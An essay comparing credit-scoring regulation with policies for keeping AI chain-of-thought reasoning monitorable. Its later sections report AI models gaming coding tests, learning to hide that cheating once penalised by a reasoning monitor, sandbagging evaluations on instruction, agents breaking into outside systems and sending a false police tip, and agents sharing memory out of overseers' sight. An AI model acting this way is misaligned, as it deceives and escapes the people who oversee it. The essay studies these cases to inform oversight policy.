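Credit companies can confuse people without trying to manipulate them. The 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues describes a consumer who might be praised for using little of her credit and also warned that having fewer than five accounts makes her look risky. She can't tell whether to borrow more or less. Both statements could follow from the same formula, but she would need to see it to know how they fit together.

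The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a lender may not need to give its actual reasons for refusing credit. As Babic and Cohen describe her view, the lender must show that the refusal was justified, and it can cite any true and legitimate ground. If the applicant's income and credit score were both low, the lender could cite either one. Babic and Cohen reply that people use reasons to plan. An applicant who is told that her income was too low may spend a year raising it, only to be refused again because the model had relied on her credit score. American law is consistent with their view, since Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually considered or scored.

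### A regulator that can't read the whole model

Rudin wants to avoid explanations of complex models altogether. Blattner and colleagues ask whether a regulator could get good results from an imperfect explanation by choosing what it covers. They treat the problem as a two-player game.

The regulator sets the rules. The lender then studies its data and picks the model that predicts repayment most accurately. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as scores that remain reliable in a recession, and it can't follow a model with hundreds of variables. It sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables.

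The regulator can respond in two ways. It can require the lender to build a model from those few variables and nothing else, and then it controls the whole result. Or it can allow any model, provided the summary shows the coefficients it wants. In that case the lender's best choice is

$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\,\beta^R + r(x)$$

where $x_S$ stands for the variables in the summary and $\beta^R$ for the coefficients the regulator demands. The remainder, $r(x)$, is whatever part of the lender's preferred model the summary can't describe. The lender obeys on the part the regulator sees and pleases itself on the rest.

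A made-up example with two yes-or-no facts shows what is at stake. Half of the borrowers have defaulted before, and half of each group has a home-equity line. The lender treats a home-equity line as a clear sign of reliability. The regulator wants it to count for less, because people with large lines may get into trouble when house prices fall. The table gives each side's preferred estimate of the chance of repayment, and what a model based only on past defaults would say:

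| Borrower | Lender | Regulator | Past defaults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, home-equity line | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| No past default, no line | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| Past default, home-equity line | 76% | 73% | 70% |
| Past default, no line | 64% | 67% | 70% |

If the regulator insists on the simple model, the model's estimates are off by 1 point for the top two groups and 3 points for the others. From the regulator's point of view, the average squared error is 5.

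Now suppose the regulator allows the lender's model but asks for a summary by past defaults, because they affect the scores most. The lender's scores average 90% for people without a past default and 70% for people with one. Those are the averages the regulator wanted, so the lender passes without changing anything. Every group's score is still off by 3 points, which gives an average squared error of 9. The regulator would have done better to require a simple model.

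If the regulator asks instead for a summary by home-equity line, it sees the disagreement. The lender's scores average 84% for people with a line, while the regulator wants 81%. For people without one, the scores average 76% and the regulator wants 79%. Once the lender lowers the first group's scores by 3 points and raises the second group's by 3, they match the regulator's preferences exactly, with zero error. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer. A summary by past defaults is an agnostic explainer, because it describes the model as a whole without regard to what the two sides disagree about.

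Their general result compares two errors. Write $f^L$ and $f^R$ for the models that the lender and the regulator would each prefer. Allowing a complex model is better for the regulator when

$$\min_\beta\, \mathrm{E}\bigl[(f^L - f^R - x_S'\beta)^2\bigr] \;<\; \min_\beta\, \mathrm{E}\bigl[(f^R - x_S'\beta)^2\bigr]$$

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary does not capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal model that a simple model does not capture. The two sides can use different sets of variables. If the disagreement is small or easy to describe, and good prediction is complicated, the regulator should allow complex models and check them for that disagreement. If the disagreement is large and spread over many variables, the regulator should require simple models.

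### What the result assumes

The regulator in this model knows the distribution of the data and what its own ideal model would be, so it can work out where the lender's preferences differ from its own. A real supervisor might not discover that home-equity lines had been the problem until a recession.

The lender is also fairly honest. It summarises the model it actually uses, and it aims only to predict accurately, not to discriminate or to hide anything in the part the summary leaves out. A lender that wanted to do either could comply on the few variables in the summary and use hundreds of others as it liked.

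In an earlier draft, Blattner and colleagues explain why punishing lenders for bad results, instead of examining their models, can backfire. Loans may go bad because the lender took too much risk or because the economy collapsed, and a regulator can't tell which from the results alone. A careful lender could respond by refusing every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid.

### The tests on credit bureau files

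Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on their 300,000 files, with a regulator that wanted smaller differences between racial groups. The files didn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. None of the models used this information directly. The agnostic summary used the five variables that best predicted default, while the targeted summary used the five that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority.

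| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no check | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

With a targeted summary, the complex model treated the groups more equally than either simple model and predicted more accurately. This is good evidence that requiring a simple five-variable model would have been a mistake for this regulator.

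However, the check removed 57% of the complex model's advantage in squared error over the lender's five-variable model. The resulting error, 0.1031, is the same as that of the commercial credit score alone. A regression with all 518 variables might have been another good compromise, but the researchers didn't report its approval gap.

Their other test involved a regulator worried about recessions. They took 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. In bad times, a lender with the targeted summary approved 63.5% of defaulters, compared with 64.8% without a check and 67.8% with five variables. The agnostic summary did nearly as well, at 64.0%, because many of the variables that predict default also identify people most exposed to a downturn.

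Blattner and colleagues conclude that the regulator and the lender both do better with a checked complex model than with a simple one. For the lender, this depends on the measure. With the checked complex model, it approved fewer defaulters and more good borrowers than with a five-variable model, in good times and bad. But the paper measures the lender's interest by squared error, with 80% of the weight on good times. By that measure, the lender would prefer its own five-variable model, which has an error of about 0.123, compared with 0.131 for the complex model with the targeted check.

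The summaries also show how much an explanation depends on its purpose. In the test on racial gaps, the two summaries described the same credit score but shared only two of their five variables. One was mostly about missed payments and debt collection, while the other included average credit limits and whether people paid off their cards.

The agnostic summary also gives a negative coefficient to the number of accounts that were ever 60 days late, which taken literally means that more late accounts reduce the predicted risk. On its own, a higher number is associated with more defaults. A coefficient's sign can reverse like this when variables overlap, as this one does with the percentage of accounts ever paid late. A regulator can allow for this, but a borrower given it as a reason would be baffled.

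### Babic and Cohen on facing the trade-off

Babic and Cohen agree with Rudin that explanations produced afterwards often fail the people who receive them. They are less confident that an interpretable model will always predict as well as a complex one. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can't beat the best model overall, but the gap could be large or small. Rudin points out that if many different models predict almost equally well, one of them is likely to be simple.

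They also doubt that simplicity always helps. A rule that required an applicant to enter 10,000 facts about herself would be useless for planning, even if the arithmetic were simple. They think a general ban on complex models would hold back innovation while nobody knows which methods will work best for which problems.

They propose reversing the burden of proof, so that developers would use an interpretable model unless they had evidence that an opaque one was more suitable. They suggest that an outright ban on opaque models might still be wise in some areas, such as criminal justice and the allocation of donated organs. They argue that people may reasonably accept less accurate decisions in those areas in return for knowing the real reasons. They object most to offering an explanation after the fact and pretending that nothing has been given up.

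The credit results allow this kind of open discussion. In the earlier illustration, a rule limiting lenders to five variables would cause about 150 extra defaults per 10,000 applicants and deny loans to 120 people who would have repaid. Legislators could decide that this was too much harm to accept for a model everyone can follow. A well-built scorecard with 30 or 40 variables is much easier to justify, because it would probably lose less accuracy and a validator could still inspect every band.

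### Where the studies agree

The studies' accuracy results conflict less than their conclusions do. When the models used the same prepared variables, a simpler method had an AUC 0.006 higher than boosted trees on FICO's data and 0.005 lower on the bureau files. Even a difference of 0.005 could be worth money to a lender with millions of customers, but neither result supports the idea that lenders have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one.

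All of these researchers also accept that a general-purpose explanation can miss what matters most. Rudin, like Babic and Cohen, takes this as a reason to prefer interpretable models, while Blattner and colleagues take it as a reason to design each explanation around a particular worry.

They differ partly because the explanations they discuss are for different readers. A targeted summary is for a regulator that wants to control one aspect of thousands of decisions. It doesn't tell a refused applicant why the lender turned her down. A lender could pass the regulator's check while sending inaccurate notices, so Rudin's complaint on the applicant's behalf would still stand.

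A direct test would be to fit a model like Duke's to the 300,000 bureau files, using perhaps 40 variables, and compare it with boosted trees at the same approval rate. If the two approved nearly the same number of eventual defaulters, most of the ten-point gap between the five-variable model and the trees would come from using too few variables. If a large gap remained, lenders would have a much better argument for using models that nobody can read.

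## Which lending rules would carry over to AI reasoning

Lending regulators have required explanations, tested models and made banks justify complexity, and AI policy researchers now propose versions of all three. In the credit bureau tests, a regulator often did best by allowing a complex model and checking it for one particular problem. Overseers who know what misconduct they fear in an AI model might likewise allow complex reasoning and check for that misconduct. But unlike a scorecard, a reasoning model can write its own explanation and learn from how people judge it.

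### A refusal letter and a chain of thought compared

A rejected loan applicant can spot some errors in her refusal letter because she knows, for example, whether she has ever missed a payment. She also has a reason to complain. The usual reader of a chain of thought is another model, which has only the information its developer gives it, and customers often can't see the text. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend publishing it, because developers who expected the public to read their models' reasoning would feel pressure to clean it up. A disclosure rule modeled on the refusal letter could therefore make the explanation worse. A rule granting confidential access, like a bank examiner's, would fit better.

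A lender has to explain itself when it refuses credit, and everyone can tell when it has refused. An AI agent's misconduct is not obvious in this way, so someone has to read all of its reasoning, or a sample, to find out whether any occurred. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". Wider reviews could have a clearer trigger, such as a new architecture, much as a European bank needs new approval for a material change to its capital model.

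An examiner can put an applicant's details back into a scorecard and get 110 points again. Nobody can recalculate a chain of thought in this way, so overseers have to test it on cases where they already know what the model did. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had such a case at OpenAI. During training, an advanced reasoning model found two ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems. It could quit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the software skip them. A simple text search found both afterwards, which let the researchers score two monitors:

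| What the monitor read | Caught quitting early | Caught skipping tests | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The reasoning clearly helped. But the researchers could calculate these percentages only because the cheating was crude enough for a text search to find.

A lender that gives up a complex model can return to a scorecard, but scorecards can't do tasks such as writing software. For those tasks, the nearest substitute is a smaller language model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model can match a larger one this way and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall. This works only for tasks the smaller model can do.

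The loss of performance is also much harder to estimate for AI. In the two credit studies, simpler and more complex models differed by about 0.005 in AUC when they used the same prepared variables. For AI, Anwar and colleagues restored part of a compressed model's reasoning using about a fifth of the tokens that compression had saved. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a 2025 forum post, gives a much higher estimate from an informal poll of technical AI safety specialists. Their median guess was that unreadable reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AI matches people at most intellectual work. That would cut the cost of reasoning in the earlier illustrative bill from $800,000 a day to $80,000. The guesses varied enormously, and no published experiment with latent reasoning has come close to a tenfold saving.

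### What happens when training rewards good explanations

A lender can reword its refusal letters without changing its scorecard, so an examiner can check the new wording against the same calculation. An AI developer can't separate a model's reasoning from its actions in this way, because the same weights produce both. Rewarding the model for reasoning that looks honest also changes the weights that produce its actions.

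Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model. They gave it coding problems with failing tests and told it not to edit the tests, but left it able to do so. When they rewarded it only for passing, it cheated more and more, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught nearly every case. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A simplified version of such a reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{tests pass}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{monitor flags the reasoning}]$$

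Here is what the model would earn:

| What the model does | Tests pass? | Flagged? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | No | No | 0 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | Yes | No | 1 |

Early in training, the model became more capable without cheating more than before. With further training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating, and the monitor missed the cheating. The table suggests that both could happen because a real solution and silent cheating earn the same reward, so the model learns whichever it can manage.

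Regulation B can require accurate reasons in a refusal notice because the requirement doesn't alter the scorecard. A law that set a minimum score for honest-looking reasoning would encourage developers to train for the score, and their models might hide more as a result. This is the main reason not to copy the refusal notice. A rule about the developer's conduct is safer. It could cover whether the developer kept its graders from seeing the reasoning, stored the text, and let outsiders read it.

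The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It allows for exceptions, because rewarding individual steps of reasoning might one day prove safer overall even if it made the text harder to monitor.

Outsiders could partly check whether a developer had followed such a rule. The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* could identify models that researchers had trained with direct pressure on their reasoning. But some pressure is hard to avoid. If engineers use a monitor to find flaws in training and fix only those, they may favour kinds of cheating the monitor can't detect. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but hadn't found evidence of it.

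### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require an AI developer to keep its models' reasoning readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which covers developments up to October, describes disclosures on the subject by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as voluntary.

Europe comes closest. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies report monitorability in a "model report" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't require a model to reason in text.

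The model report resembles the file a bank submits to the ECB, except that a bank needs permission to use its capital model. The AI Office can read a report and ask questions. Preparing one should cost little for a developer that already tests monitorability. But a developer could comply even if its newest model writes almost nothing a monitor can use, as long as it reports this truthfully.

The Stack points to another part of the AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to build in logging. The EU has postponed that requirement for credit scoring until December 2027. Even then, a log could probably meet the requirement without including any of the system's reasoning, as long as it recorded when the system scored an applicant and what data it used.

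American lending law applies to some AI decisions indirectly, because lenders must give accurate reasons to the applicants they refuse. But a bank might be able to meet that duty with a model that writes no reasoning, if it could find the real factors some other way.

### Disclosure: five indicators and a measure of depth

The version of *Transparency Disclosures* that the ICML 2026 conference accepted asked developers for access to chains of thought for qualified outsiders and for four indicators. The November edition counts access as a fifth indicator and adds details of the model's architecture. Its authors chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for qualities such as how informative they were and whether outsiders could verify them. The last column gives one way a developer could comply in form only:

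| Indicator | What the developer provides | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and design details for qualified outsiders | Brief access for one friendly evaluator |
| Naturalness | A score for how easily people can follow the reasoning | High marks for tidy text that omits the important part |
| Faithfulness | Results from tests covering several kinds of failure | Choosing tests the model is known to pass |
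| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system | Testing only obvious misconduct |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Comparing against a poor action monitor |

The July edition measured naturalness by the proportion of tokens that were human language, so a string of unconnected English words would have scored well. The newer legibility score is better, but it still can't detect missing evidence, which was Astra's main problem.

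Uplift is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. In the OpenAI training run, reading the reasoning raised the share of cheating caught by 53 percentage points when the model cheated by quitting early, and by 17 points when it cheated by skipping tests. A developer could truthfully report either number. Uplift can also fall for a good reason, such as a better action monitor.

These indicators most resemble the American rule that a refused applicant must get her credit score and the main factors that lowered it. In both cases, outsiders learn a result but can't recalculate it. Access would let them check it, which is why *Transparency Disclosures* treats access as the basis for verifying the rest. OpenAI has made checking easier by releasing most of its monitorability datasets and the code for its main score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). However,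 published tests can end up in a later model's training data.

Reporting the indicators would take little extra work, since all three developers already publish system cards and each indicator has been reported by at least one of them. Raw reasoning is more sensitive, because a competitor could train its own model on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

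Redwood Research wants companies to report opaque serial depth, which is how much a model can compute in sequence between readable tokens. The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This proposal is closer to the ECB's approach, because a supervisor would learn about a design before customers depended on it.

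The calculation itself costs little. Sheffield and colleagues say an ordinary consumer AI model can produce a good estimate from the design details. Redwood suggests that a third party could verify the figures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective. They would work less well if only two or three loyal employees knew how a model was built.

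Sheffield and colleagues have tried to close several loopholes. For example, a developer can't report the depth of a shallower model just because it gets similar test scores. Other loopholes are harder to close. A company could develop a skill in a model with hidden reasoning and then train an ordinary model to imitate it, so Sheffield and colleagues ask companies to disclose when they do this. Agents could also share parts of their internal memory. This may add little depth but let them communicate without people seeing it, so Redwood also wants companies to describe how their agents communicate.

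Depth also doesn't reflect length penalties, so a developer could use them to shorten a model's reasoning by 90% and still report the same depth.

### Audits and outside tests

AI developers could adopt validation more directly than any other part of bank supervision. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes the policy specialist Dean Ball comparing the dispute over Astra's design to people arguing about a listed company's finances without audited accounts. Ball wants legislation to set up a system in which independent experts examine developers' design decisions and report their views to the government and the public. Pachocki has called for mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

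Redwood Research describes how the experts might give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. They would first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the instructions, and finally train it to evade the monitor. They would also look at real misconduct and identify the largest step of reasoning that the model left out of its text. Redwood suggests a review about every six months, plus an extra one if a new method greatly increases depth.

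Bank validators don't need the training step, because a scorecard can't recognise a test or try to fail one. According to the safety overview, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. A validator who took its results at face value might therefore underestimate what it could do. OpenAI's tests don't establish that Astra underperforms without being instructed to.

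This kind of review would cost far more than adding a table to a system card. Outside experts need time, computing power and access to unreleased models, and few people are qualified to do the work. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its agent tests of Astra's monitorability before release. An unfinished assessment like this might satisfy a law that required only "an external assessment". Under the 2011 bank guidance, validators were supposed to have enough influence to get a model changed. An AI audit rule without that condition would be much easier to satisfy.

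*Transparency Disclosures* suggests two ways to get deeper access. Evaluators could work inside each developer, where they would learn more about that company. Alternatively, an independent verification organisation could examine all developers by the same methods, which would make results easier to compare.

### Reasoning as evidence after an incident

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make their systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinise. It starts from that year's incidents, in which agents from several companies broke into outside systems. In one, agents from Anthropic sent a false tip to a real police department.

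Accountability depends partly on what investigators can learn after an incident. An agent that enters another company's computers may have misread its instructions, believed it was in a simulation, or known it was exceeding its authority, and its actions could look the same in all three cases. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, as saying that the investigators relied heavily on chains of thought.

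Lending examiners also need stored records. They can test a refusal letter because the bank still has the application and the score. The AI service in the earlier example writes 80 billion reasoning tokens a day, or roughly 320 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Storing that text would cost the developer very little compared with the $800,000 it takes to generate. Nobody would have to grade the reasoning, so a storage rule would put no pressure on training.

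Privacy is the harder problem, because the text would include customers' medical questions and business plans. A developer could also technically comply by keeping only summaries, or by training a model to write so little that the archive would be useless.

### A shared limit on unreadable designs

The strictest proposals would limit what developers may build. Their nearest equivalent in lending is the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular, under which a lender couldn't use a model if the model's complexity kept the lender from giving accurate reasons for its credit decisions.

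Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe three ways to coordinate: a voluntary agreement between companies, domestic policy, or an international agreement. The choice depends on the monitorability tax. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the same researchers, adds that governments could refuse to buy models that aren't monitorable enough, which would give developers a commercial reason to comply.

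A shared commitment helps because part of the tax comes from competition. If $c$ is the direct cost of keeping reasoning readable and $b$ is the business a developer loses to rivals that don't, then

$$T = c + b$$

Suppose $c$ is $10 million a year, $b$ is $50 million, and readable reasoning is worth $30 million to the developer. If it acted alone, it would pay $60 million for a $30 million benefit. If its competitors made the same commitment, $b$ would mostly disappear and it would pay about $10 million. But if $c$ were $40 million, each company would be better off giving up readable reasoning even if all the others gave it up too, so a voluntary agreement probably wouldn't last. American lenders don't face this problem with refusal notices, because the law also applies to their competitors.

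Opaque serial depth would be an obvious way to define the limit. The 100-layer model from the section on architectures has a depth of 8,600. Under an illustrative cap of 50,000, it could run its layers five times before each token, for a depth of 43,000. If it instead passed its hidden state along without producing text, it would exceed the cap at the sixth step. So a cap can easily exclude the most worrying designs, but it still leaves developers room to add loops with each new generation of models. A stricter cap would prevent this, but might also ban designs that do little harm.

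Outsiders could check the cap the same way they would check Redwood's depth reports. Nobody knows how much value would be lost under the cap, because nobody can measure the value of designs that developers never build. Checking compliance with an international agreement would be harder, because inspectors could verify a declared model and still miss an undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also notes that monitoring every running copy of a model is difficult.

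The industry's own recommendations leave developers more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else equal, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals. It also says developers should publish monitorability results and use them when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. Its example is rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The phrase "all else equal" is a serious weakness when designs differ in cost. If a new design halves the price of an answer, all else isn't equal, and a developer can adopt it without violating the recommendation.

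### OpenAI's unspecified limit

OpenAI went a little further in the system card for Astra, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds another way to show that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that the company didn't explain how it would define the limit.

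The promise therefore lets OpenAI decide later where the limit is, and cross it if OpenAI decides that its new evidence is good enough. A bank that predicts 200 defaults, by contrast, sets the acceptable range before it sees the result. OpenAI could do the same by promising, for example, not to release a model if the monitor misses more than 10% of sabotage in a test that outsiders run. People could still argue about the test, but anyone could see whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

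Pachocki has also written that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed". The company has given some reason to believe this by publishing unflattering results and paying to monitor Astra widely. But it released Astra after finding that monitorability had fallen. *Transparency Disclosures* takes this as a sign that damage to a developer's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning.

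### Objections to regulating readable reasoning

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objects that chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile to be worth organising the industry around. He calls it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" in an exchange that *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that a useful method shouldn't be abandoned before there is a replacement, and that researchers have learned to measure how far they can rely on it. Another OpenAI employee predicts that within a year, monitors that read a model's internals will be better than those that read its text. Greenblatt thinks they might overtake text monitors only because the text will have become almost worthless.

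Achiam is right that writing one technique into law is risky. Regulation B suggests a way to reduce that risk. It requires accurate reasons but lets lenders choose how to find them, so the same rule has applied to hand-calculated scorecards and to Shapley values. *Transparency Disclosures* similarly specifies what developers should report but lets them choose the test, so two developers' figures may not be comparable. A cap on depth would be harder to keep up to date, and Sheffield and colleagues already acknowledge a flaw in their measure, which gives one DeepSeek model a high depth because of long but very small calculations.

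Achiam argues that publishing training or design methods also helps other developers catch up, and that only an extraordinary public interest justifies it. This objection is stronger for publishing an architecture than for publishing a single depth figure, and confidential reports would address much of it.

The burden on companies that comply is more serious for AI than for lending. A bank can't avoid American law by moving its statisticians abroad while it keeps lending to Americans. An AI developer could do its research in one country and sell the results in many others, and a developer that complies could lose customers to a foreign rival. The co-author who reported the informal poll doubts that coordination could survive if unreadable reasoning were more than about three times as efficient as readable text. At three times, the illustrative bill would fall from $800,000 a day to about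 $267,000. A government could try to apply the same rule to every model sold in its market, but it would have to verify foreign developers' claims.

The same post describes a danger with no close parallel in lending. If a restriction held for several years and then collapsed, developers might suddenly put large stocks of computing power into the newly permitted designs, and capabilities could jump. Its author was undecided whether this danger outweighed the benefit of a few more years of readable reasoning. Research on how to monitor the restricted designs would reduce the risk, and Delaney and colleagues recommend starting it now in case efforts to preserve readable reasoning fail.

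A rule might also protect text that no longer reveals much. Models are getting better at controlling what they write and at solving problems without writing. OpenAI is somewhat reassured that Astra doesn't seem able to hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary text. *Astra is hard to monitor* responds with the example of a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. She can still use it to record train times, as long as she doesn't write down what they are for. A model could similarly do much of its planning in readable text and leave out only the purpose.

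This objection is strong against a law that only required models to write out their reasoning, because a developer could obey it and a monitor could still learn nothing. It is weaker against a rule tied to uplift. If reading the reasoning raises the share of cheating a monitor catches by 35 percentage points, as it did in OpenAI's 2025 results, the text is worth protecting at considerable cost. If repeated tests on the kinds of misconduct people fear most showed that good monitors gained only one or two points, regulators would have grounds to drop the rule and spend the money on other methods.
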